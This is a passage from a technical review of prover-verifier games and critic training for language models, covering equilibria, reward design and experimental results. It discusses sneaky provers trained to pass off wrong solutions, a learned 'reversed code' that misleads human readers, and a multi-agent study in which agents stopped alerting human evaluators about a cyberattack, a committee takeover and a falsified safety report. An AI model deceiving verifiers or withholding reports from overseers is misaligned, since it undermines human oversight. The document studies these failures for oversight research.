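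If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the good protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But so is a useless one in which the prover sends blank messages and the verifier ignores all messages, because neither player can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone.

The verifier must also commit before it sees the claim. Otherwise it can always give the verdict that is right for that claim, without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues considered all eight possible move orders. The equilibria match the complete and sound protocols exactly only in the two where the verifier commits first, before seeing the claim. Other games may need a different leader. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover leads because the proof of soundness builds the opponent's strategy by playing a fixed prover against itself.

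Real training only approximates this. Anil and colleagues alternated updates between the two networks, and in the guessing game they updated the verifier five times for each prover update, so the verifier barely acted as a leader. Training still worked because each prover update treated the current verifier as fixed. They prove that this kind of gradient descent reaches the good protocol in the guessing game, while a prover whose updates anticipate the verifier's response ends up sending only blanks.

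### Pointing at the evidence

Their second task used small images of blue and red pixels, each containing one plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover's message could influence which part. The messages had no preset meaning.

The prover and verifier settled on a sensible protocol. If the image contained a blue plus, the prover sent its location, and the verifier looked there and accepted. Otherwise, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier looked there and rejected it.

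For comparison, the researchers trained another pair with a fully shared goal, in which the prover also earned its reward for a correct verdict. They then froze both verifiers and optimised provers against them. Both verifiers still accepted every true claim when shown the right message. The verifier from the prover-verifier game rejected nearly every false claim, while the one from the shared scheme rejected none. (The tables label these figures precision, but with every true claim accepted, only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, can be zero.)

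Both schemes used the same true labels, but under the shared reward the prover never tried to pass off a false claim, so the verifier could simply trust its messages. Whether a shared reward also makes the two models less strict with each other is a separate question. The task is tiny, and the verifier's performance fluctuated during training. The reported figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs.

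### The argument for verifier-led equilibria

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to mathematics problems. The prover now writes a whole solution, and the verifier gives it a score from 0 to 1. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles: a helpful prover should write a correct solution, and a sneaky prover should write an incorrect one. (The sneaky generator in SPC only plants errors in existing steps.) Two rules govern the prover's reward:

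- A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher verifier score earns more.

The verifier's loss is zero only when it scores correct solutions 1 and incorrect ones 0. Its interests therefore match the helpful prover's and conflict with the sneaky prover's.

In this version, completeness also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the complete and sound outcomes. The proof that every complete and sound outcome is such an equilibrium is short. The helpful prover's solutions are already correct and score 1. The sneaky prover gets 0 for any incorrect solution and even less for a correct one, which would break its role. The verifier makes no mistakes, so no player gains by changing strategy.

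The other direction starts from an equilibrium:

1. The verifier's loss must be zero, because it could have committed to scoring every solution perfectly, whatever the provers did.
2. The helpful prover must solve every problem, because otherwise it would gain by switching to a correct solution. Those solutions must score 1, or the verifier would have a loss. This gives completeness.
3. Suppose some incorrect solution scored above 0. The sneaky prover would gain by submitting it, because its present solution is either incorrect with a score of 0 or correct and against its role. At an equilibrium no such gain exists, so every incorrect solution scores 0. This gives soundness.

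The proof depends mainly on its first step, which assumes that a perfect verifier is available. A small language model may be unable to score every solution correctly, however it is trained. If a perfect verifier is available, the order of moves hardly matters, since the same steps also work for a Nash equilibrium. The proof also assumes that provers are deterministic and can produce any solution. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't fit these assumptions and that training may not find an equilibrium.

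### What happens when verifiers make mistakes

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) examines what happens to Anil and colleagues' original guarantee when the verifier is imperfect. That guarantee assumes there is a verifier that uses no randomness and never accepts a false claim. The standard theory of interactive proofs allows two kinds of error. The completeness error is the highest chance of rejecting a true claim, and the soundness error is the highest chance that any prover can get a false claim accepted. A proof system is valid if the two errors add up to less than 1. Every true claim is then more likely to be accepted than any false one, and repeating the procedure can widen the gap.

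By their Proposition 7, when such errors are allowed, a system can be valid without being a verifier-led equilibrium, or the reverse. In the example, the input is a number from 0 to 3, and the claim is that it is odd. The prover sends a number as its message. The verifier accepts only the messages 1 and 2 with probability 5/8, and only 0 and 1 with probability 3/8.

Suppose the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. True claims always pass, and no prover strategy gets a false claim through more than 5/8 of the time, so the system is valid. But it isn't an equilibrium, because when the number is 2, the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2 instead of 0. This switch does little harm, because the system remains valid.

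An equilibrium that isn't valid would be more worrying. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that one could arise because the verifier minimises its average loss, so it may do worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. Their worked example of such an equilibrium contains a slip. The prover supposedly sends 3 when the number is 3, although it has a strategy that would send 1, which the verifier always accepts.

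The proposition's point also holds in a simpler case. Suppose 10 percent of claims are true, 60 percent contain error A and 30 percent contain error B. The verifier can reject a claim outright or run one of two tests on the prover's argument. Both tests pass every true claim, but the first misses error A and the second misses error B.

| Verifier's strategy | True claims accepted | Error A accepted | Error B accepted | Average log loss |
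|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a test at random | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Rejects outright 75% of the time, otherwise runs the second test | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0.22 |

The first strategy is valid. The second has the lowest average loss of any available strategy, much lower than the first's, but it accepts true claims and claims with error B equally often, so its verdict does not help distinguish them.

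Hammond and Adam-Day fix this by replacing averages with worst cases. The verifier's loss becomes the completeness error plus the soundness error, and the prover's loss becomes the completeness error minus the soundness error. Their interests still align on true claims and conflict on false ones. In the table above, the verifier's loss is now 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the first strategy and 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 for the second, so minimizing the loss favors the first strategy, which is the valid one.

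They prove that the valid systems are exactly the approximate verifier-led equilibria of this new game. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the verifier's loss is the same quantity that defines validity, and they set the tolerance for "approximate" so that any total below 1 qualifies. Training is harder, because nobody can test a verifier on every possible claim. They suggest adding an adversary that searches for the worst cases, or relying on the average when a problem is regular enough that a verifier that does well on average also does well in the worst case. Their experiments use simpler methods.

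### One prover, competing provers and cooperating provers

Hammond and Adam-Day use the same framework to compare several protocols. The table's last column gives the class of problems each protocol could settle if the provers had unlimited computing power.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message to the verifier | NP |
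| nip | One | Verifier asks questions over several rounds | PSPACE |
| Debate | Two, competing | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two, cooperating | Verifier questions each separately | NEXP |

NP contains problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP allows proofs of exponential length. Cooperating provers rank highest in the table because the verifier can check their answers against each other. The provers can plan together in advance but can't communicate during questioning. They share a reward with each other but still oppose the verifier on false claims.

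The first experiment tested whether the verifier could tell if two small graphs were the same apart from the labels on their nodes. The verifier's network was too shallow to do this alone. Under nip, it learned to recognise matching pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task, in which a verifier can pick a node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Anil and colleagues' game does not allow questions, and this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The result is better evidence for letting the verifier ask questions than for any particular reward.

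The second experiment was closer to real use. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and GPT-4o played the provers. The verifier judged Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. Over eight rounds, the researchers fine-tuned each model on transcripts in which it had earned a reward. All the protocols beat a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip did best, improving accuracy by about 11 percent. With the cooperating provers, the verifier also had the fewest programs that it got wrong on all ten attempts.

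The verifier in the debate protocol rejected too many programs. One likely reason is that a prover arguing for rejection needs to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line. The training method made this worse because it kept only the transcripts in which the verifier was right, and a verifier that rarely accepts programs produces few examples of correct acceptance.

When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with true labels, both debate and the verifier trained alone improved. Some of the 11 percent gain therefore probably comes from a poorly trained baseline. The ranking of protocols is also uncertain because it depended partly on how the verifier learned from its transcripts.

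### Helpful and sneaky provers

The 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI was the first large test of these games with language models. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using true labels and a balanced mix of solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
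2. The researchers froze the verifier and trained the prover against it by reinforcement learning, with the prompt assigning the helpful or the sneaky role at random.

Both models then went back to their starting weights, and only the mix of solutions for the verifier changed. Freezing the verifier in the second phase roughly imitates a leader that has committed to its strategy.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people given 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A prover trained only for correct answers scored highest on the problems, but its solutions eventually became almost unreadable.

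The verifier's size mattered a great deal. The researchers measured it by the computing power used for pretraining, relative to the prover.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Stable training |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness over the rounds |

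Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions, and that a prover of the verifier's own size can more easily predict its mistakes. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If equal size does make mistakes easier to predict, that is a problem for co-training designs in which one model plays both roles. However, equal size only made robustness harder to improve and did not lower it at the start. Among the stable sizes, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. No test attacks succeeded after the first round against the verifier with one hundredth of the prover's compute, while the verifier with one thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

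The most successful reward did not meet the theorem's conditions. It gave a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even one that fitted the prover's role. A reward that followed the conditions more closely worked less well. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and a small classifier could tell them apart throughout the run, whereas under the successful reward it was close to guessing by the last round. The researchers think the verifier learned to recognise who had written a solution instead of whether it was right, which would mean that a sneaky prover is useful to the verifier only if its wrong solutions resemble the helpful prover's work.

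The researchers also tried giving the prover no role and rewarding it only for a high verifier score, with the verifier retrained on true labels after each round. The verifier still generally became harder to exploit, but people didn't find the solutions significantly easier to judge. So fresh labels and repeated attacks may explain much of the gain in robustness, with or without separate roles.

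### Separating solving from explaining

Training for readable solutions reduced accuracy. The helpful prover reached about 60 percent, against 80 percent for the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and a second could turn its reasoning into a readable argument.

Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to produce correct answers, then freeze it. A faithful translator must rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator is given the true answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. The verifier learns from true labels to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

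Completeness now means only that the verifier accepts every translation whose answer is correct, so the solver is allowed to fail some problems. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the outcomes that are complete, sound and faithful to the solver.

When the solver is wrong, both translators in the theoretical game try to get a wrong answer accepted. The experiment's reward reduces this conflict by penalising the faithful translator for making a wrong answer unusually convincing.

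Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter model for the solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter model for the verifier. After eight rounds, they tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

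The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so the tax nearly disappeared. This result is less impressive given that the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game is also a weak comparison because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

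It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they ran no tests with people. In their printed example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The faithful translation from the last round works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translation takes the same two steps but gives 126. Neither includes the addition that would show which answer is right.

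## Paying both for the same outcome

In a prover-verifier game, the generator and the verifier want the same verdict only when the claim is true. A shared outcome reward goes further and gives both of them the same payment for the same final result in every case. What they learn then depends on which result the developer pays for:

- the correctness of the generator's answer, according to a true label;
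- the correctness of a revised answer, which the generator writes after reading the verifier's critique;
- the verifier's own approval of the answer.

The benefit of a shared reward is clearest when the generator revises its answer after a critique. In a zero-sum game, the verifier earns its reward by showing that an answer is wrong, so it has no reason to explain how to fix the error. If the game also scores the revision, a useful hint lowers the verifier's own reward. Under a shared reward, the best critique is the one that leads to a repair. Sharing also removes the generator's incentive to bury an error in dense prose, since an uncorrected error lowers both rewards, and the verifier's incentive to quibble over a right answer.

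However, in Anil and colleagues' experiment with coloured pixels, the verifier trained with a fully shared goal ended up accepting every false claim an adversarial prover made.

### What each outcome pays for

In the running example, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, suppose that the generator revises every answer the verifier flags. It repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils a fraction d of the flagged right ones. Both parties then earn the following:

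| Verifier | Label on the first answer | Label on the revised answer | Verifier's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest checker | 60 | 78 − 6d | 58 |
| Always accepts | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Always objects | 60 | 80 − 60d | 0 |

A label on the generator's first answer gives the verifier nothing to learn from, because the verifier responds after that answer is written and can't change it. If GRPO compares several critiques of one answer, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. A shared label can train the verifier only if it grades a final answer that the verifier can affect, for instance by prompting a revision or by choosing which of several answers to submit.

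Rewarding both models for approval has the opposite problem, since the verifier controls the reward completely. An honest verifier approves 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so it earns 58, but it would earn 100 by accepting everything. Honest checking would still teach the generator something, because right answers pass far more often than wrong ones, but this reward trains the verifier to stop checking honestly. The section on joint drift covers experiments that measured the resulting collapse.

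Rewarding the revised answer's correctness looks much better, because accepting everything now earns only 60 points. The honest checker earns 54 points from right answers it accepts, 18 from repairs, and 6 − 6d from right answers that stay right after a false alarm. However, a verifier that always objects earns more than the honest checker when d is below about 0.037. It gives the generator a second try at the four wrong answers the honest checker missed, and its false alarms lose few points if the generator rarely spoils a right answer.

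If the repair rate also varies, so that the generator repairs a fraction r of the flagged wrong answers, honest checking beats blind objecting when d/r is above about 0.074. This matches the earlier result for the smallest fine per false alarm that makes honest checking the better strategy when the verifier earns a point per confirmed catch. Here, the loss from spoiled answers replaces that fine. A developer can set a fine, but d and r depend on the generator and change as it learns. If the generator gets better at ignoring bad criticism, d falls, which also weakens the verifier's incentive to be accurate.

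### Critics that earn by successful revisions

Xie and colleagues measured these rates. Their method, CTRL, first trained a critic to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to the test results, then rewarded the critic when a fixed generator's revised program passed its unit tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, only 7.88 percent of the generator's first programs were correct. The paper gives repaired and spoiled programs as percentages of all problems. The table below converts these to shares of the initially wrong and initially correct programs, respectively.

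| Critic | Programs right after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After imitation | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |

The last column understates d, because it also counts right programs that the critic accepted. So d was at least 0.11 even with the best critic, and the repair rate was far below one half, which means blind objection would have done badly. The same is probably true on MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks. The generator was right on 78 percent of them, and the trained critic's advice repaired 11 percent of the wrong programs and spoiled 1.8 percent of the right ones, a spoil-to-repair ratio of about 0.17. With that mix of answers, blind objection beats a checker that is right 90 percent of the time only when the ratio is below about 0.03.

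But a critic can learn lopsided judgments without objecting to everything. Suppose it gives an answer a probability p of being wrong. By objecting, it gains p × r on average and loses (1 − p) × d, so objecting pays when

p > d / (r + d)

An accuracy reward puts this threshold at one half. If we use the CodeContests shares as rough values for r and d, the threshold is about 0.68, so the critic maximizes its reward by letting many probable errors pass. With the MBPP+ shares, the threshold is about 0.14, so the critic maximizes its reward by objecting to many answers that are probably right. A reward for successful revisions therefore teaches the critic when to intervene rather than which answers are wrong.

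*Critique-RL* found this problem in training. In its first experiments, a critic commented on grade-school mathematics solutions from a frozen 3-billion-parameter generator, and *Critique-RL* compared three rewards:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise;
- the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the first answer, so that spoiling a right answer costs a point;
- 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for leaving a right answer right.

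The first two rewards produced overly cautious critics, which protected right answers but led to few wrong ones being fixed. The third produced an aggressive critic, which led to more fixes but kept turning right answers into wrong ones. Each critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

The threshold above explains most of this. Subtracting the first answer's correctness changes the reward for every critique of that answer by the same amount, so the first two schemes should behave alike. The third divides the penalty for spoiling an answer by five, which lowers the threshold from one half to one sixth when r and d are equal.

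The remedy trains the critic in two stages. The first rewards it only for judging the generator's first answer correctly. In the second, it earns 1 if the generator's revision is correct, plus 0.2 if its own verdict is correct, with a penalty for moving away from the first-stage critic. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. "Verdict accuracy" is how often the critic judged the first answer correctly.

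| Critic's training | Final answers right | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | none |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Revision reward only, by Xie and colleagues' method | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, but no accuracy term or penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

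Most of the improvement in verdict accuracy comes from rewarding verdicts at all. Training with only the second stage, which mixes both rewards from the start, reaches 79.7 percent verdict accuracy. Running the first stage before it adds about three points, though part of that gain may come from longer training, since each stage lasts 500 steps. Repeating both stages raised the final accuracy to 51.0 percent and the verdict accuracy to 86.5 percent.

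The gains in final answers are smaller. The 9.02-point improvement in the paper's abstract, for the 7-billion-parameter model, is relative to having no critic. Compared with the revision reward alone, the average gain over the same three datasets is 3.9 points, while verdict accuracy rises by 9.1. Verdicts and advice seem to help each other a little. When the researchers supplied the true verdict at test time, leaving the critic only to give advice, the two-stage critic still did better.

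The CodeContests results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning cut the share of correct programs that the critic's advice broke from 38 to 11 percent, but the critic's verdicts barely improved. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 68.55 to 69.10, with a 3.8-point gain on one class of program partly offset by a 2.4-point loss on the other. The earlier imitation stage, which did use true results, had raised the average by more than seven points. The critic had apparently learned to give advice that does less harm when its verdict is wrong.

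That skill carried over to settings the critic had not trained in. The critic learned from single revisions, but five rounds of critique and revision raised the CodeContests pass rate to 16.2 percent. With GPT-4o as the generator, five rounds raised the pass rate from 20.6 to 25.5 percent. Because the reward left out running time, one side effect was slower programs. On LiveCodeBench, another benchmark, 16.6 percent of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5 percent of the first attempts, although more of the revised programs passed overall.

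### When the generator learns too

Both experiments froze the generator, so they show how the reward affects a critic but not how the critic and generator develop together. In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained all the roles at once, with one set of weights. The model writes a web page, criticises it, and rewrites it. A browser tests both versions by clicking through them and checking whether they do what the task requires. The critic sees only the requirements and the page's code, not the test results.

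For each task, the model writes three pages, and the researchers pick a working but imperfect one. The critic writes three critiques of that page, and the model rewrites the page three times for each critique. The critic can then earn two kinds of reward. The first, D, scores its verdicts on the individual requirements:

D = (accuracy on failed requirements) + (accuracy on satisfied requirements) − 1

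This formula deals with the weakness of the plain accuracy reward. A critic that always objects scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always accepts. A checker that is 90 percent accurate on both met and failed requirements scores 0.8, whatever the mix. The formula loses this protection if a page fails every requirement, because D then depends only on accuracy for the failed ones. The second reward, H, is the average test score of the three rewritten pages minus the score of the original page.

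The full method rewards the critic with D alone for the first 15 updates, then with H + 0.2 × D. The table shows the rewritten pages' scores on two benchmarks when training starts from a 9-billion-parameter model.

| Critic's reward | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic, the model just rewrites | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Verdicts only (D) | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only (H) | 38.0 | 34.6 |
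| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Neither reward alone is clearly better, because their ranking depends on the benchmark. On WebRise, a critic rewarded only for improvement did worse than no critic. Staging mattered more than it did in *Critique-RL*, perhaps because H depends on how well the current model can act on advice, which it can't do reliably early in training. But WebGen-Bench contains only 101 websites, so its smaller gaps are weak evidence.

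The critic's reward also affected the first drafts, which is a drawback of sharing weights. First drafts scored 34.3 on WebRise when the critic learned from H alone, 36.9 when the model trained only to write pages, and 39.1 under the full method. So a poor reward for the critic may have hurt the generator too, and a good one may have helped it.

The rewards in this system are not fully shared. The generator's reward for its first draft is that draft's test score, and only the critic is rewarded for the improvement. This separation is useful because, if the generator were also rewarded for the improvement, the pair could raise its reward by starting from a worse draft, which is a simple form of tacit cooperation.

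### Who earned the reward?

A shared reward does not show which party earned it. Suppose the generator and verifier produce one answer, one critique and one revision, and both receive 1 if the final answer is right. A verifier that writes "looks good" under everything earns the full reward in 60 of 100 cases. An honest checker that finds a real error earns nothing half the time, because the generator fails to repair it. Over many samples the honest checker still earns more, about 78 points per 100 cases compared with 60, but the signal in any one sample is mostly noise. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A shared reward also allows free-riding, in which one party contributes nothing and collects the reward for the other's work.

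Xie et al. and Meng et al. remove part of the noise by comparing several critiques of the same first answer, so whether that answer was right affects every critique in the group equally. Meng et al. also average over three rewrites, so that one lucky rewrite counts for less.

Counterfactual credit is a more general approach. It asks how much worse the result would have been without a given party. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tests it with a "thinker", which writes some reasoning, and a "solver", which reads it and gives the final answer. The thinker's credit is

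(reward for the joint answer) − (reward when the solver answers alone)

If the solver would have been right anyway, the thinker gets no reward, and if the thinker's reasoning misled the solver, the thinker loses a point. Subtracting the solver's solo score doesn't bias training, because that score doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. It reduces noise only if the solo score is a better baseline than zero, which the paper doesn't assume is always true. The method can't calculate the solver's reward the same way, because without a solver there is no answer to score.

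With GRPO as the training algorithm, counterfactual credit scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a plain shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, for all four models tested. Each gain is about the size of the sampling error, and each figure comes from a single run. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, one model rose from 20 to 35 percent while another fell from 57.5 to 45. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with counterfactual credit. The evidence that credit assignment limits generator-verifier pairs like these is therefore weak.

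For a critic, the counterfactual is the first answer, so the critic's credit is the correctness of the revised answer minus that of the first. This is the second reward that *Critique-RL* tried, and H has the same form. The critic trained with that reward did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. Better credit assignment measures how much a critic's advice helped, but a critic that should also give reliable verdicts needs a reward for those verdicts.

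The counterfactual paper's second method adds a small adjustment for approval to the shared reward. A true label first gives the pair +1 or −1. The thinker and solver then rate themselves and each other, and the ratings decide who gets more of the credit or blame. The adjustment cannot exceed 0.2, so mutual praise cannot make the reward for a wrong answer positive. The ratings produce two weights that add up to about one, so this part is a small zero-sum game inside a shared reward. After a right answer, each party would have earned more by rating itself high and the other low. On MATH500, this method matched the plain shared reward or beat it by up to 1.4 points. Its results were mixed elsewhere.

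### A shared reward for a whole organisation

The credit problem should get worse with more parties. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested a shared reward on teams of up to nine agents, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. One agent acts as chief executive and hires specialists, who communicate on a message board and work in the same set of files. At the end, training computes a single advantage from the team's total reward and applies it to everything the agents wrote, without estimating what each one contributed.

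Zarov and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K2.5 avoided this by training only the coordinating agent and freezing the rest, partly because they could not tell which agents deserved the credit. In *Avalon-M1*, the undivided reward worked, and the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 training steps. The researchers used large batches of 200 to 900 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, which averages out much of the noise. They doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

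The agents increasingly checked each other's work, even though they weren't rewarded specifically for doing so. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work and gave a verdict rose from 40 to 67 percent. Job titles for reviewing roles, such as verifier or critic, rose from 13 to 26 percent of hires. This is the best evidence here that a shared outcome reward can make verification worthwhile by itself. But these figures measure how often the agents reviewed, not how often their reviews were right. The reward for the whole run also came from outside the team, through tests, simulated profits or a separate grading model. The teams' advantage came partly from using more computation, since a single agent that had to write as much text recovered about four fifths of the gain.

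Reporting to people outside the team fell instead. In one simulated scenario, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. The team refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which any member alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 percent at step 50 to 3 percent or less from step 150 onwards. Reporting also nearly stopped in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a third scenario, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, a shared reward encourages checks that improve the team's result but not those that only benefit people outside it.

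### RL Tango: cooperation with separate pay

*RL Tango* is harder to classify because it rewards its generator and verifier separately, even though its description of them as reinforcing each other suggests a shared reward. The verifier's judgments of individual steps raise or lower the generator's reward, while the verifier receives a reward of 1 for matching the known label and up to 0.8 for following the required format.

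The generator is thus rewarded for the verifier's approval, even when that approval is undeserved, while the verifier is rewarded for judging correctly. Apart from the generator's extra reward for correct answers, these are the incentives of a prover-verifier game. The two cooperate through training, where the verifier gives the generator feedback on individual steps and the generator gives the verifier a changing stream of solutions to judge.

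Separate rewards did not prevent the verifier's early collapse into blind objection. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer class, dividing the verifier's advantage on each solution by the square root of the number of solutions in its class, right or wrong. As a simplification of the real update, we can apply these weights directly to the scores in the earlier case, where 95 answers out of 100 were wrong. Honest checking then scores about 10.8 and blind objection about 9.7. With the weights, honest checking scores higher until almost 99 answers in 100 are wrong, instead of 90. The same weights protect against blind acceptance later, when most answers are right.

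The verifier also trained alone for 40 steps before its marks affected the generator. With GRPO, the weight of those marks in the generator's advantage then fell from 0.1 towards 0.001 during the run, to reduce the risk that the generator would learn to exploit them.

A 7-billion-parameter generator trained for 200 updates with GRPO and true labels alone averaged 37.0 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the co-trained verifier raised this to 46.1 percent, and gains were similar with two other training algorithms. With the verifier, the generator matched the final labels-only accuracy after just 60 updates. These comparisons count generator updates and leave out the compute used to run and train the verifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model. The doubling on the AIME 2025 competition, from 10 to 20 percent, also represents only three more problems out of 30.

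A smaller experiment helps explain the gains. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size on the task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can check every step. With a frozen verifier, the generator made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up worse than a generator with no verifier, because inaccurate feedback was worse than none. With a frozen generator, the verifier improved but soon stopped, because it needed new solutions to keep learning. Both models did best when they trained together.

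The verifier is rewarded for its final verdict but not for its marks on individual steps, which the generator learns from. It could mark every step as correct, reject a wrong answer, and still receive the full accuracy reward. Its step marks improved anyway, presumably because checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict. On ProcessBench it averaged 43.9, against 32.6 for an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size.

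A printed example shows that a verdict can still be right when some of the reasons for it are wrong. The problem asks for how many integers a certain expression is a real number, and the generator answers 1,000. The verifier rightly rejects this answer and catches two real sign errors, but it then gives a count of 899 and objects to including the number 1. The correct count is 901, which includes 1. The accuracy reward gives this critique full credit, as it did for the invented flaws in Shao and colleagues' work on proofs.

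## Why shared rewards settle and opposed rewards can cycle

At an equilibrium, neither the generator nor the verifier would gain by changing on its own. The existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because each model keeps changing while the other learns. In idealised learning, two players with the same reward improve it together until they settle, while two players with opposed rewards can keep reacting to each other indefinitely.

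### Shared rewards climb one function

A potential game has a single function, called the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes its strategy. A shared reward is the simplest case, because the reward itself is the potential. Each player moves its own parameters in the direction that raises the reward, so together the players perform ordinary gradient ascent on one function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that such learning ends at a local optimum or at a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions still lead upwards.

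The local optimum may be a bad one. Suppose the generator marks each step of its solution "checked" or "unchecked", and the verifier uses the marks to decide where to look. In a truthful code, "checked" means that the generator checked the step. In a reversed code, it means the opposite. The generator writes in the truthful code with probability p, and the verifier reads in the truthful code with probability q. Both receive 1 if their codes match and 0 if they don't, so the average reward is

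pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The slope of this reward is 2q − 1 for the generator and 2p − 1 for the verifier. Each player therefore moves towards whichever code the other uses more than half the time. Let both start at 0.45 and move by 0.1 times the slope at each step:

| Step | p and q | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 13 | 0 | 1 |

The reward rises at every step, and the pair settles on the reversed code. The two models now communicate without error, but the marks mislead any person who reads them. If the pair had started from 0.55, the same process would have led to the truthful code. When p and q start at different values, the pair settles on the truthful code if their sum is more than 1 and on the reversed code if it is less.

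Both codes receive the same reward here, so the reward doesn't favour the truthful one. Suppose a developer who can tell the codes apart gives a reward of 2 for a truthful match. For a pair with p = q, the dividing point drops from 1/2 to 1/3. A pair that starts at 0.45 now becomes truthful, but a pair that starts at 0.30 still settles on the reversed code, even though its reward is only half as large. Giving no reward for a reversed match works better, because the reward is then pq and any start above zero leads to the truthful code, even if slowly.

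These steps use exact slopes. Real training estimates them from samples, so a pair that starts near the dividing point could end up on either side of it by chance.

### Opposed rewards can go round in circles

If a = p − ½ and b = q − ½, the shared reward is ½ + 2ab, so both players are trying to make the product ab large. The dynamics are very different if one player tries to make it small.

In the zero-sum game f = xy, the generator adjusts x to lower f and the verifier adjusts y to raise it. For example, x could measure how strongly the generator favors long answers (negative values mean it favors short ones), and y could measure how strongly the verifier penalizes long answers (negative values mean it penalizes short ones). The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where the generator favors neither length and the verifier ignores length.

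With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the updates are

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

Suppose the generator starts with long answers and the verifier with no suspicion, at (1, 0). The verifier becomes suspicious of long answers, so the generator shortens them. Once the answers are short, the verifier turns against short answers, and the generator lengthens them again. If we square and add the two updates, the cross terms cancel:

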